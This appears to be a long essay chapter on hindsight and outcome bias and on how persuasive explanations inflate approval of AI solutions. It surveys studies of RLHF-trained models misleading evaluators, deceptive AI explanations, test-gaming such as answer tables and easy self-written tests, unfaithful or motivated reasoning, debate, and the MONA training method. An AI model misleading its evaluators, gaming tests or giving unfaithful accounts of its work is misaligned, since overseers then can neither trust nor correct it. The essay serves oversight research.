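Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For the British victory, the odds rose from 0.338/0.662 = 0.51 to 0.572/0.428 = 1.34, a factor of 2.6. On average, the odds about doubled, and they tended to rise by a larger factor for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

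The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered. One statement was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who knew no outcome rated it 4.28, those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Students who were given an outcome interpreted the facts to fit it, whether or not it was true.

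Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than before. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and overestimated them by 8.7 points.

People also misremember estimates they actually made. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving an event a higher probability than they had if they believed it had happened, and a lower one if they believed it had not.

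Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. They also replicated a related experiment on judgements about the future, with 608 people and *d* = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. Pinto (2024), the other failure, reports the result in almost the same words, so the two studies may share data.

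Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on the effect, in fields from labour disputes to medical diagnosis, so one failure in Brazil casts little doubt on its existence, though it suggests that the effect is not always large. Christensen-Szalanski (1991), in *Hindsight bias*, combined earlier studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of roughly 0.35. On that estimate, the bias might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people, and in some situations nobody's.

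### Rating a decision by its result

A designer's approval is usually a judgement of quality, which Fischhoff did not measure. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

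Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but they showed the bias anyway.

A doctor might know something about a patient that the description leaves out, and the outcome would then be a clue to what the doctor knew. So Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler can't have such knowledge. A man can take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth 0.8 × 300 = $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated taking the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

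The last of the five experiments tested trust in future decisions. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if a red card came up. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching was a small mistake if the first card was red, because that suggested the unknown deck had many red cards, but it was sensible if the first card was black. The classmate whose first card was black had therefore decided better, yet 12 students became less willing to let that classmate decide again and only 3 became more willing. When the first card was red, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

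Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each person saw only one version. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was *d* = 1.10 when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Both effects are well above those in Baron and Hershey's original study, but the comparison is rough because their students each rated several versions.

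Only 44 people in the replication said that the outcome should not count, and they also showed a bias of 0.64. When participants rated whether it should count, the average was above 4 on a 5-point scale, so most were applying a standard they openly held. People who believe that good results make good decisions will not correct a judgement just because they are told it is biased.

As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome. The studies therefore don't show how much success raises approval and how much failure lowers it. Only the effect of success matters for a designer looking at a successful solution, so the full difference between the success and failure ratings probably overstates the excess approval.

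### Inventions that look obvious

The law professor Gregory Mandel studied how people judge whether an invention was obvious, a judgement in which hindsight matters a great deal. To be patentable in the US, an invention must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field when the inventor applied. Mandel notes in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that neither Congress nor the courts have defined "obvious". Judges and jurors, who have already seen the invention, have to imagine what a specialist would have thought of before it existed.

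Mandel presented fictitious inventions to mock jurors. According to 271 Patent Blog (2006), jurors who didn't know the inventor's solution were substantially more likely to judge the solution non-obvious than those who did. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than other legal judgements. His later comparison of real decisions weakly supports the idea that technical training reduces the bias slightly.

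People in these experiments thought less of an answer once they knew it. A designer who learns how a surprising solution works may likewise decide that it wasn't very clever, just as Go players who now find move 37 natural may underestimate how strange it was in 2016.

### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

Explaining why an event might have happened can make people think it more likely, even when they have no evidence that it did happen. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. The researchers then revealed that they didn't know what had happened to the patient. People who had explained the event still thought it more likely than did people who had not. This also happened when participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

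Derek Koehler reviewed this kind of experiment in 1991 and proposed that people explaining a claim temporarily assume it is true. In his account, they then notice the evidence that fits, read ambiguous evidence as support, and neglect the alternatives. When they return to judging whether the claim is true, they rely on a one-sided set of reasons.

Accurate causal information may not protect people from hindsight bias. Meuer (2022) studied the bias in 40 Wikipedia articles and in three experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited articles. The writing was more biased when an event created a stronger need for an explanation and when more causal information about it was available. So a designer who reads a well-researched account of why a solution worked could still be too sure that it was bound to work.

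The moment when an explanation "clicks" can also affect belief. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) produced such moments with anagrams in *The dark side of Eureka*. In an example from Indiana Public Media's *How Eureka Moments Can Warp Our Judgement*, people read that "ithlium" is the lightest of all metals, unscrambled the word, and then rated how true the statement was. Solving the anagram provided no evidence for the claim.

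Lewis (2020), in *I Knew It*, reports that the 300 participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram in them, even if the statements were false. Bownds (2021), in *The dark side of Eureka*, reports *d* = 0.63 for the effect when participants had an Aha! experience. Familiarity may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Researchers can choose who gets an anagram, but not who solves it or has an insight, and a sentence that sounds familiar is both easier to complete and easier to believe.

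A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, used statements of general beliefs, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". In its first experiment, which had 3,000 participants and included a direct replication, people again rated the statements as truer when they had solved the anagrams and felt an insight. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, the effect appeared only when the insight and the statement came at the same time. This fits the theory that people mistake a feeling caused by the puzzle for a reaction to the claim.

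### Whether a sense of understanding is any guide

In 2002, the philosopher J. D. Trout used psychological findings of this kind to criticise how people choose explanations. He argued that people often accept an explanation because it gives them a satisfying sense of understanding, which hindsight bias and overconfidence can produce whether or not the explanation is correct. For Trout, a good explanation describes the world accurately, regardless of how it feels to the person who hears it.

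Henk de Regt replied in 2004 that Trout was right about the feeling but wrong to reduce understanding to it, because scientists also need the skill to use a theory. De Regt's test is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without calculating it exactly. For example, people who understand that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

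Designers can apply de Regt's test to themselves. If they understand why a set of rules like Babak Hodjat's depends on its order, they should be able to work out which inputs will fail after somebody swaps two rules, but they will probably get stuck if they only feel that they understand. Passing this test would not fully answer Trout, since people can become skilled at using a false theory, as astronomers did when they predicted the positions of planets for centuries with a system that put the Earth at the centre.

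In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question enough. They need some such signal because nobody has time to investigate everything. Relying on this feeling is usually sensible, since real understanding tends to produce it. But someone who can create the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop inquiring too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which make it easy to explain almost any event, and simple numerical measures that stand in for complicated values.

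Warren, in a digest for the British Psychological Society, quotes a similar warning from Laukkonen's team that advertisers and news media may exploit insight to persuade people. The anagram experiments support part of Nguyen's account, since they suggest that a feeling of insight can fail to match the evidence. But they measured how true people thought a statement was, and did not test whether people with the feeling stopped looking for errors. It is plausible that they do, and this would harm a designer more than a modest rise in confidence, because the designer would never run the test that could correct an early mistake.

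### What reduces the effects

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. The instruction to ignore the outcome barely changed Fischhoff's results. In a later study of his, described in *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted even though participants knew about it and had been told to avoid it. Mandel's explicit jury instructions didn't help either. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, also concludes that warnings have little effect, and suggests that changing how people think about the past might do more.

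*Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (271 Patent Blog, 2006) mentions one partial exception from research on commercial lawsuits. Mock jurors showed significantly less hindsight bias when a defence lawyer told them that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", but the same approach failed in a case about whether an invention was obvious.

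Considering the opposite works better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Among those told which diagnosis was supposedly correct, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had to write down one reason for each of the three. Ross found that explaining a possibility makes it more believable, so explaining its rivals should restore some of the balance. But in 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking for ten thoughts about alternatives, rather than two, made the bias worse. People found it hard to think of ten and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were unlikely.

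Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking for a rating. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, many students remembered their first rating of a case and repeated it when the case came back with a different outcome. The two ratings were identical in 46 per cent of the matched pairs. People evidently tend to stick to an earlier judgement, which is good if that judgement was sound, but these students already knew one outcome when they made theirs.

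The surest method is to record people's judgement before they learn the answer. Mandel proposed separating the question of obviousness from the rest of a patent trial where possible, so that jurors could consider the problem before seeing the solution. According to 271 Patent Blog, this produced far more accurate decisions than current methods, though it was not a complete solution. Recording a judgement in advance also preserves it if memory changes. Nixon's trips could distort what the students remembered, but the original questionnaires still held the figures they had given. Such a record can show that a designer has changed their mind, but not whether the first or second verdict was right.

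### Inflated approval and lost surprise

Outcome bias is the effect most likely to inflate approval of a surprising solution, because it directly raises the rating of the choice. The card experiment suggests that it could also make a designer too willing to trust the system's next choice. Explaining a solution and having a moment of insight would raise belief in the explanation's claim. This would inflate confidence in the solution's quality if the claim is that it works, and could inflate confidence in its legitimacy if the claim is that the rules permit it, as in Claude's reasoning about the ticket.

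Hindsight bias mainly makes a solution seem less surprising. A designer who thinks "I should have seen that coming" may still dislike the solution, and may blame themselves more for missing an exploit. But hindsight bias can indirectly lead to undeserved approval, because a designer who is less surprised may not look for faults. Robert Feldt looked for a fault in his aircraft simulator because the scores were suspiciously good, and he might not have done so if they had seemed predictable. Designers may also misremember what they meant to allow, much as Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered what they had predicted. This is an extrapolation, since no experiment here tested memories of intentions. Such errors would matter most for loosely worded tasks, where what was permitted depends on what the designer intended.

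Some revisions in hindsight are justified. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. After another Gurkha victory, the judge can properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win above 50 per cent. Baron and Hershey also accept that an outcome can reveal what a decision maker knew. They had to use roulette wheels and known probabilities to make the outcome irrelevant. A designer looking at a strange solution rarely knows the probabilities and can often learn a lot from the result. Reasons can also be evidence, as when AlphaDev's proof shows that a sorting step needs to compare only two numbers.

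Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer gives a strange solution a 20 per cent chance of working. It then passes a test that all working solutions pass but only 10 per cent of broken ones do. The odds that it works rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the designer should now give it about a 71 per cent chance. Staying at 20 per cent would be an error, but a designer who claimed to have given it 71 per cent before the test would be showing hindsight bias.

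## How a persuasive explanation can produce approval

In the experiments with wars, operations and anagrams, nobody had refined the explanations to win the readers' approval. Developers who train an AI system on people's ratings can refine its explanations in this way without meaning to. If raters read the system's explanation before they rate its solution, training rewards explanations that raise the ratings, including ones that make a bad solution sound good.

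In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the system's outputs. Developers use those ratings to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how a person would rate an output, because asking a person every time would cost too much. They then adjust the system so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. *R*\* measures what the developers want, such as a correct answer. *R*(human) is the rating a person gives in limited time, and *R*(train) is the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training raises *R*(train) directly, but it raises *R*\* only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad.

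Suppose each output consists of a solution and an explanation. Improving either one can raise the rating, and the rating doesn't show which improved. On a hard task, a better explanation may well be easier to find than a better solution. If so, training will mostly improve the explanations, even when the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### What happens to the value of approval

In a hypothetical example of the damage this can do, a designer reviews 1,000 solutions, 20 per cent of which are exploits. At first the designer approves 90 per cent of the good solutions and 30 per cent of the exploits. Training then improves the explanations but leaves the solutions unchanged, and the designer approves 95 per cent of the good solutions and 85 per cent of the exploits.

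| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good solutions approved (of 800) | 720 | 760 |
| Exploits approved (of 200) | 60 | 170 |
| All approvals | 780 | 930 |
| Exploits as a share of approvals | 60/780 = 7.7% | 170/930 = 18.3% |

Without any review, the designer would expect 20 per cent of the solutions to be exploits. Among approved solutions, the expected share is at first 7.7 per cent, so the review is well worth doing. With the better explanations, that share rises to 18.3 per cent, and the designer learns almost nothing from approval.

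A designer who watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 78 to 93 per cent and probably conclude that the system had improved. Designers do approve 40 more good solutions, but they also approve 110 more exploits.

The calculation also assumes that the share of exploits stays at 20 per cent, but it could rise in training. Exploits were initially 60 percentage points less likely to be approved than good solutions and are now 10 points less likely, so the ratings do much less to discourage them.

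### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on people. They did not instruct their models to mislead anyone, either in prompts or in training examples. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team gave 35 evaluators the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests.

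The team trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One imitated people's ratings of answers in this task, and the other imitated the general preferences of users who compare chatbots online. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF |
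|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

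The evaluators were still careful. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. But RLHF had changed the material they were judging. Before RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

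Training also made wrong programs harder to catch, even though the programs came without an explanation. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students had to rely on tests, and some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the student accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8 per cent of the problem's official tests, but not the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent.

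Unlike GenProg's empty list, which passed the tests that had guided the search, these programs passed tests that people wrote afterwards. Training had apparently favoured programs that pass the kind of test people tend to write, so a new test is not automatically an independent check.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct rather than for winning approval, the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself. However, both models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. A designer who spends a week on one surprising solution should catch more errors, although newer systems also produce work that takes longer to check.

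### What an explanation adds to a wrong verdict

A system can also mislead people with a bare verdict. To measure how much an explanation adds, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared verdicts with and without explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others also saw reasons, which GPT-3 had written to support whichever label the researchers gave it. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

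A deceptive label alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72, so most of the damage came from the label.

Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. People believed false headlines less when the reasons given did not support the label. But a system trained on approval would learn to avoid obvious gaps in logic, as Wen's question-answering model did.

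Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones. This evidence is weaker because they had not registered the comparison in advance and had selected the explanations for quality. They also mislabeled one of the trivia items they print, treating "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The figures for headlines don't depend on this item.

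Current AI systems are much more persuasive than GPT-3, which is now very old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

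The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages as short as the debaters' and sent as slowly, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

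Policy proposals can't be checked against a correct answer, so this experiment can't show that people came to approve of something wrong. But the findings about the volume of claims should worry a designer who reads a long technical justification, because more claims would make it both more convincing and harder to check.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A designer who returned to a solution after several months might therefore be less influenced by the explanation, but by then the solution would often be in use.

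*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure, language models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false answers. Arguments for false answers did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the right answer. But a designer facing a surprising solution is usually unsure, and confidence is a poor guide to being right. In the same study, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

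### False, selective and unrelated explanations

An explanation can be false. It might include invented statistics, as in Wen's experiment, or a claim that a kernel passed a test nobody ran. A designer can catch a false explanation by checking each claim, if there are few enough of them.

Checking each claim doesn't help when the explanation is true but selective. Someone could defend GenProg's sorting program by correctly saying that its output never contains two numbers in the wrong order, while leaving out that the output contains no numbers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues in which human advisers argued for assigned answers. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. To catch an omission, the designer has to ask what is missing, which is difficult without knowing the subject.

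A plausible explanation may also have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its solution. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a model that has to repair a faulty program and can see the tests. The model can submit a table of the expected answers while its written reasoning describes a search for the bug. Everything it writes about the bug might be accurate, but the program passes the tests because of the table.

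This mismatch matters more for some verdicts than for others. A proof justifies AlphaDev's missing third number, however the program found the shortcut. But a designer who wants to predict how the system will behave on the next task needs the actual reason. If the model fixed one bug by analyzing it, it can probably fix others, whereas a table of answers is useless once the tests change.

To measure how often models disclose what influenced them, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned a cue that had changed their answer. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing before they answer, described the cue much more reliably than other models. Chua and Evans also found signs that training with reward models makes explanations less faithful, which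 fits the mechanism behind Wen's results. However, their questions were artificial, and a cue in a question differs from an exploit that a model finds itself. Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

Even an accurate record of a model's reasoning can mislead. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small language model to prefer one kind of option, such as an immediate payoff over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly wrote justifications for doing so. In one case the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning.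 The written reasoning may accurately show how the model reached its answer, but it was biased towards that answer from the start.

They then asked an untrained copy of the same model to judge whether answers followed the principles, once with the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. They counted the answers it rejected without the reasoning but approved with it. In all five settings, that number grew during training. This is close to a direct comparison of verdicts before and after an explanation, and the explanation made the verdicts worse.

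The judge, though, was a weak model. When Howe and Carroll used a more capable judge, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases. They also ran each experiment only once. The results show that a justification can overturn a correct verdict, but not how often this would happen with a human designer.

Howe and Carroll rewarded the model only for which option it chose, not for how well it justified that choice. It still produced excuses when new instructions conflicted with what it had learned. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had reported similar behaviour in models trained on feedback from simulated users. Those models' reasoning almost always defended harmful actions as good for the user, even in situations the researchers had designed to make this defence as hard as possible.

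### Adding an opposing explainer

If the problem is that one side controls the explanation, a natural remedy is to have another system argue against it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked people questions about science-fiction stories that the people were not allowed to read. Two copies of a language model that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

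People answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly with no help, 78 per cent with the single adviser and 88 per cent with the debate. Letting people question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made language-model judges more accurate when they heard a debate, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser, because wrong advisers gained more from the selection than right ones. Selecting for approval is therefore harmful when only one side is heard, but it can be useful when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side, at least where the truth is easier to defend.

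Later experiments with human judges suggest the same conclusion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew.

| Study | Accuracy before and after one-sided advice | Accuracy before and after debate |
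|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

One-sided advice helped in Khan's experiment but not in these two. A likely reason is that Khan's judges knew nothing about the story, so even a biased adviser gave them information. The gain in the last row probably overstates the benefit of debate somewhat, since the judges in that group started lower and had more room to improve.

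Single advisers may also look worse in these experiments than they would in practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human judges of AI advice, notes that other researchers have criticised the comparison because the experimenters assign the adviser's side, so half of the advisers have to defend a wrong answer. A real system might usually recommend a solution that works, although one that has learned to exploit its tests would be more like the advisers in these experiments.

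Debate also has limits. Khan's debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues concede that without this tool, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The models were also no cleverer than the judges and differed only in having read the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared several methods of oversight. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger.

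These experiments also used questions with known answers. In Claude's airline ticket case, an opponent in a debate could have raised the possible downgrade and the ambiguous clause on cabin changes. Anthropic would then have seen both sides when it chose the word "legitimate". But neither side could have established what the airline's rule was meant to prevent, because nobody had written that down.

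Another approach is for the system to give the designer checks to carry out instead of an explanation to accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses such exchanges using the rate at which a check passes a false claim and the rate at which the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are 50 and 10 per cent, which are invented numbers. A false claim then survives one check at most 60 per cent of the time, and five independent checks at most 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the time. If the checks all share a blind spot, however, the later ones add nothing to the first. For example, an empty list would pass all five checks if each tested only whether the list was in order.

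### Testing whether the listener can solve new cases

De Regt's test is whether people can use what they think they understand. One way to apply it is to give them problems that the explanation didn't cover. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers searched the internal calculations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that corresponded to plans. They kept the patterns that were missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples.

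According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, each grandmaster first tried to solve positions that illustrated three or four of these concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuations from its search, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct afterwards, on new positions |
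|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the opponent's king, then retreated it. The grandmaster called this clever after seeing the continuations, but could easily have said so without understanding much. The player's results are better evidence of understanding. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept at the start, and later found two of four in new positions.

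Each player saw only 12 or 16 positions per round, so the fourth player's gain amounts to one extra position. Together, the four players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the positions may have differed in difficulty, which could account for part of the change. They also describe a player who found AlphaZero's move for one concept at the start and missed it later. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

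Persuasion can win people's approval more easily than it can improve their answers on new cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* reports that judges' scores rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent on related topics they had not heard debated, and presents this as a benefit that carries over to new topics. The difference is far from statistically significant, so the debates may have corrected particular answers without teaching the judges anything they could use on other topics.

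In the chess study, "correct" meant the move AlphaZero would play. That standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and the rules of chess define winning. In other fields, a designer could learn to predict a system perfectly by learning how it exploits flaws in its evaluation. For example, a programmer who understood how Sakana's kernels reused leftover memory could predict which new kernels would pass the flawed check, but would have good reason to reject them.

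## Two training methods that disagree on when to ask for approval

Debates and new test positions help people judge an explanation they have already heard. Developers can also change when they ask for approval. In January 2025, a team at Google DeepMind proposed a training method in which overseers rate an action before they see its consequences. The same month, a team at Princeton proposed one in which people rate an AI system's advice only after they have seen how it turned out.

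The timing matters more in training than for a single finished solution such as AlphaGo's move 37, because the ratings also shape what the system does next.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI system could act on approval instead of pursuing a goal. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the standard is how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection", which is very close to endorsement on reflection.

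Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in a system's goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, whereas a system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to hide the problem. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. Christiano concedes that a chess program should play moves that are actually good rather than those Hugh thinks are good.

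To raise this limit, Christiano has Arthur predict the rating Hugh would give if he had hours to think, powerful computers, many assistants or "the benefit of hindsight", which Princeton's method requires and DeepMind's rules out. Christiano is wary of adding much more thinking time, because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, but he gives no special warning about hindsight.

### How MONA removes the reward for long plans

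Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind call their method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Myopic means short-sighted. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the undeserved reward requires a combination of at least two steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s*ᵢ learns to take the action *a*ᵢ that maximises

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + the expected value of [γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …],

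where *r* is the reward for a step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces this with

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The later rewards no longer appear. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

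Suppose an agent could disable a safety check at its first step and collect undeserved reward at its fifth. Ordinary training credits the first step with the later reward, so the agent learns to disable the check. Under MONA, the first step gets no credit for later reward, so the agent learns to disable the check only if the overseer rates that action highly at the time. An overseer who can't see what the action is for will probably find it odd. MONA can therefore prevent the exploit even if the overseer doesn't recognise it, as long as the overseer prefers some other action.

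Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or later rewards. But it has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action look promising. MONA therefore does not solve single-step reward hacking, including flattery and persuasion within one answer.

### Easy tests and coded loan applications

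In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the problem, and another model rated whether each test was valid and correct. Gemini then wrote a program and was rewarded mainly for how many of those tests the program passed. No reward depended on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

An invented example shows why this gives an ordinary agent an incentive to write easy tests. As in the experiment, the rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the program's reward.

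| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the tests, times 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Share of the tests that the program passes | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Total that ordinary training compares | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| What MONA compares for the test-writing step | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the next step easier. MONA ignores the next step and slightly favours the thorough tests.

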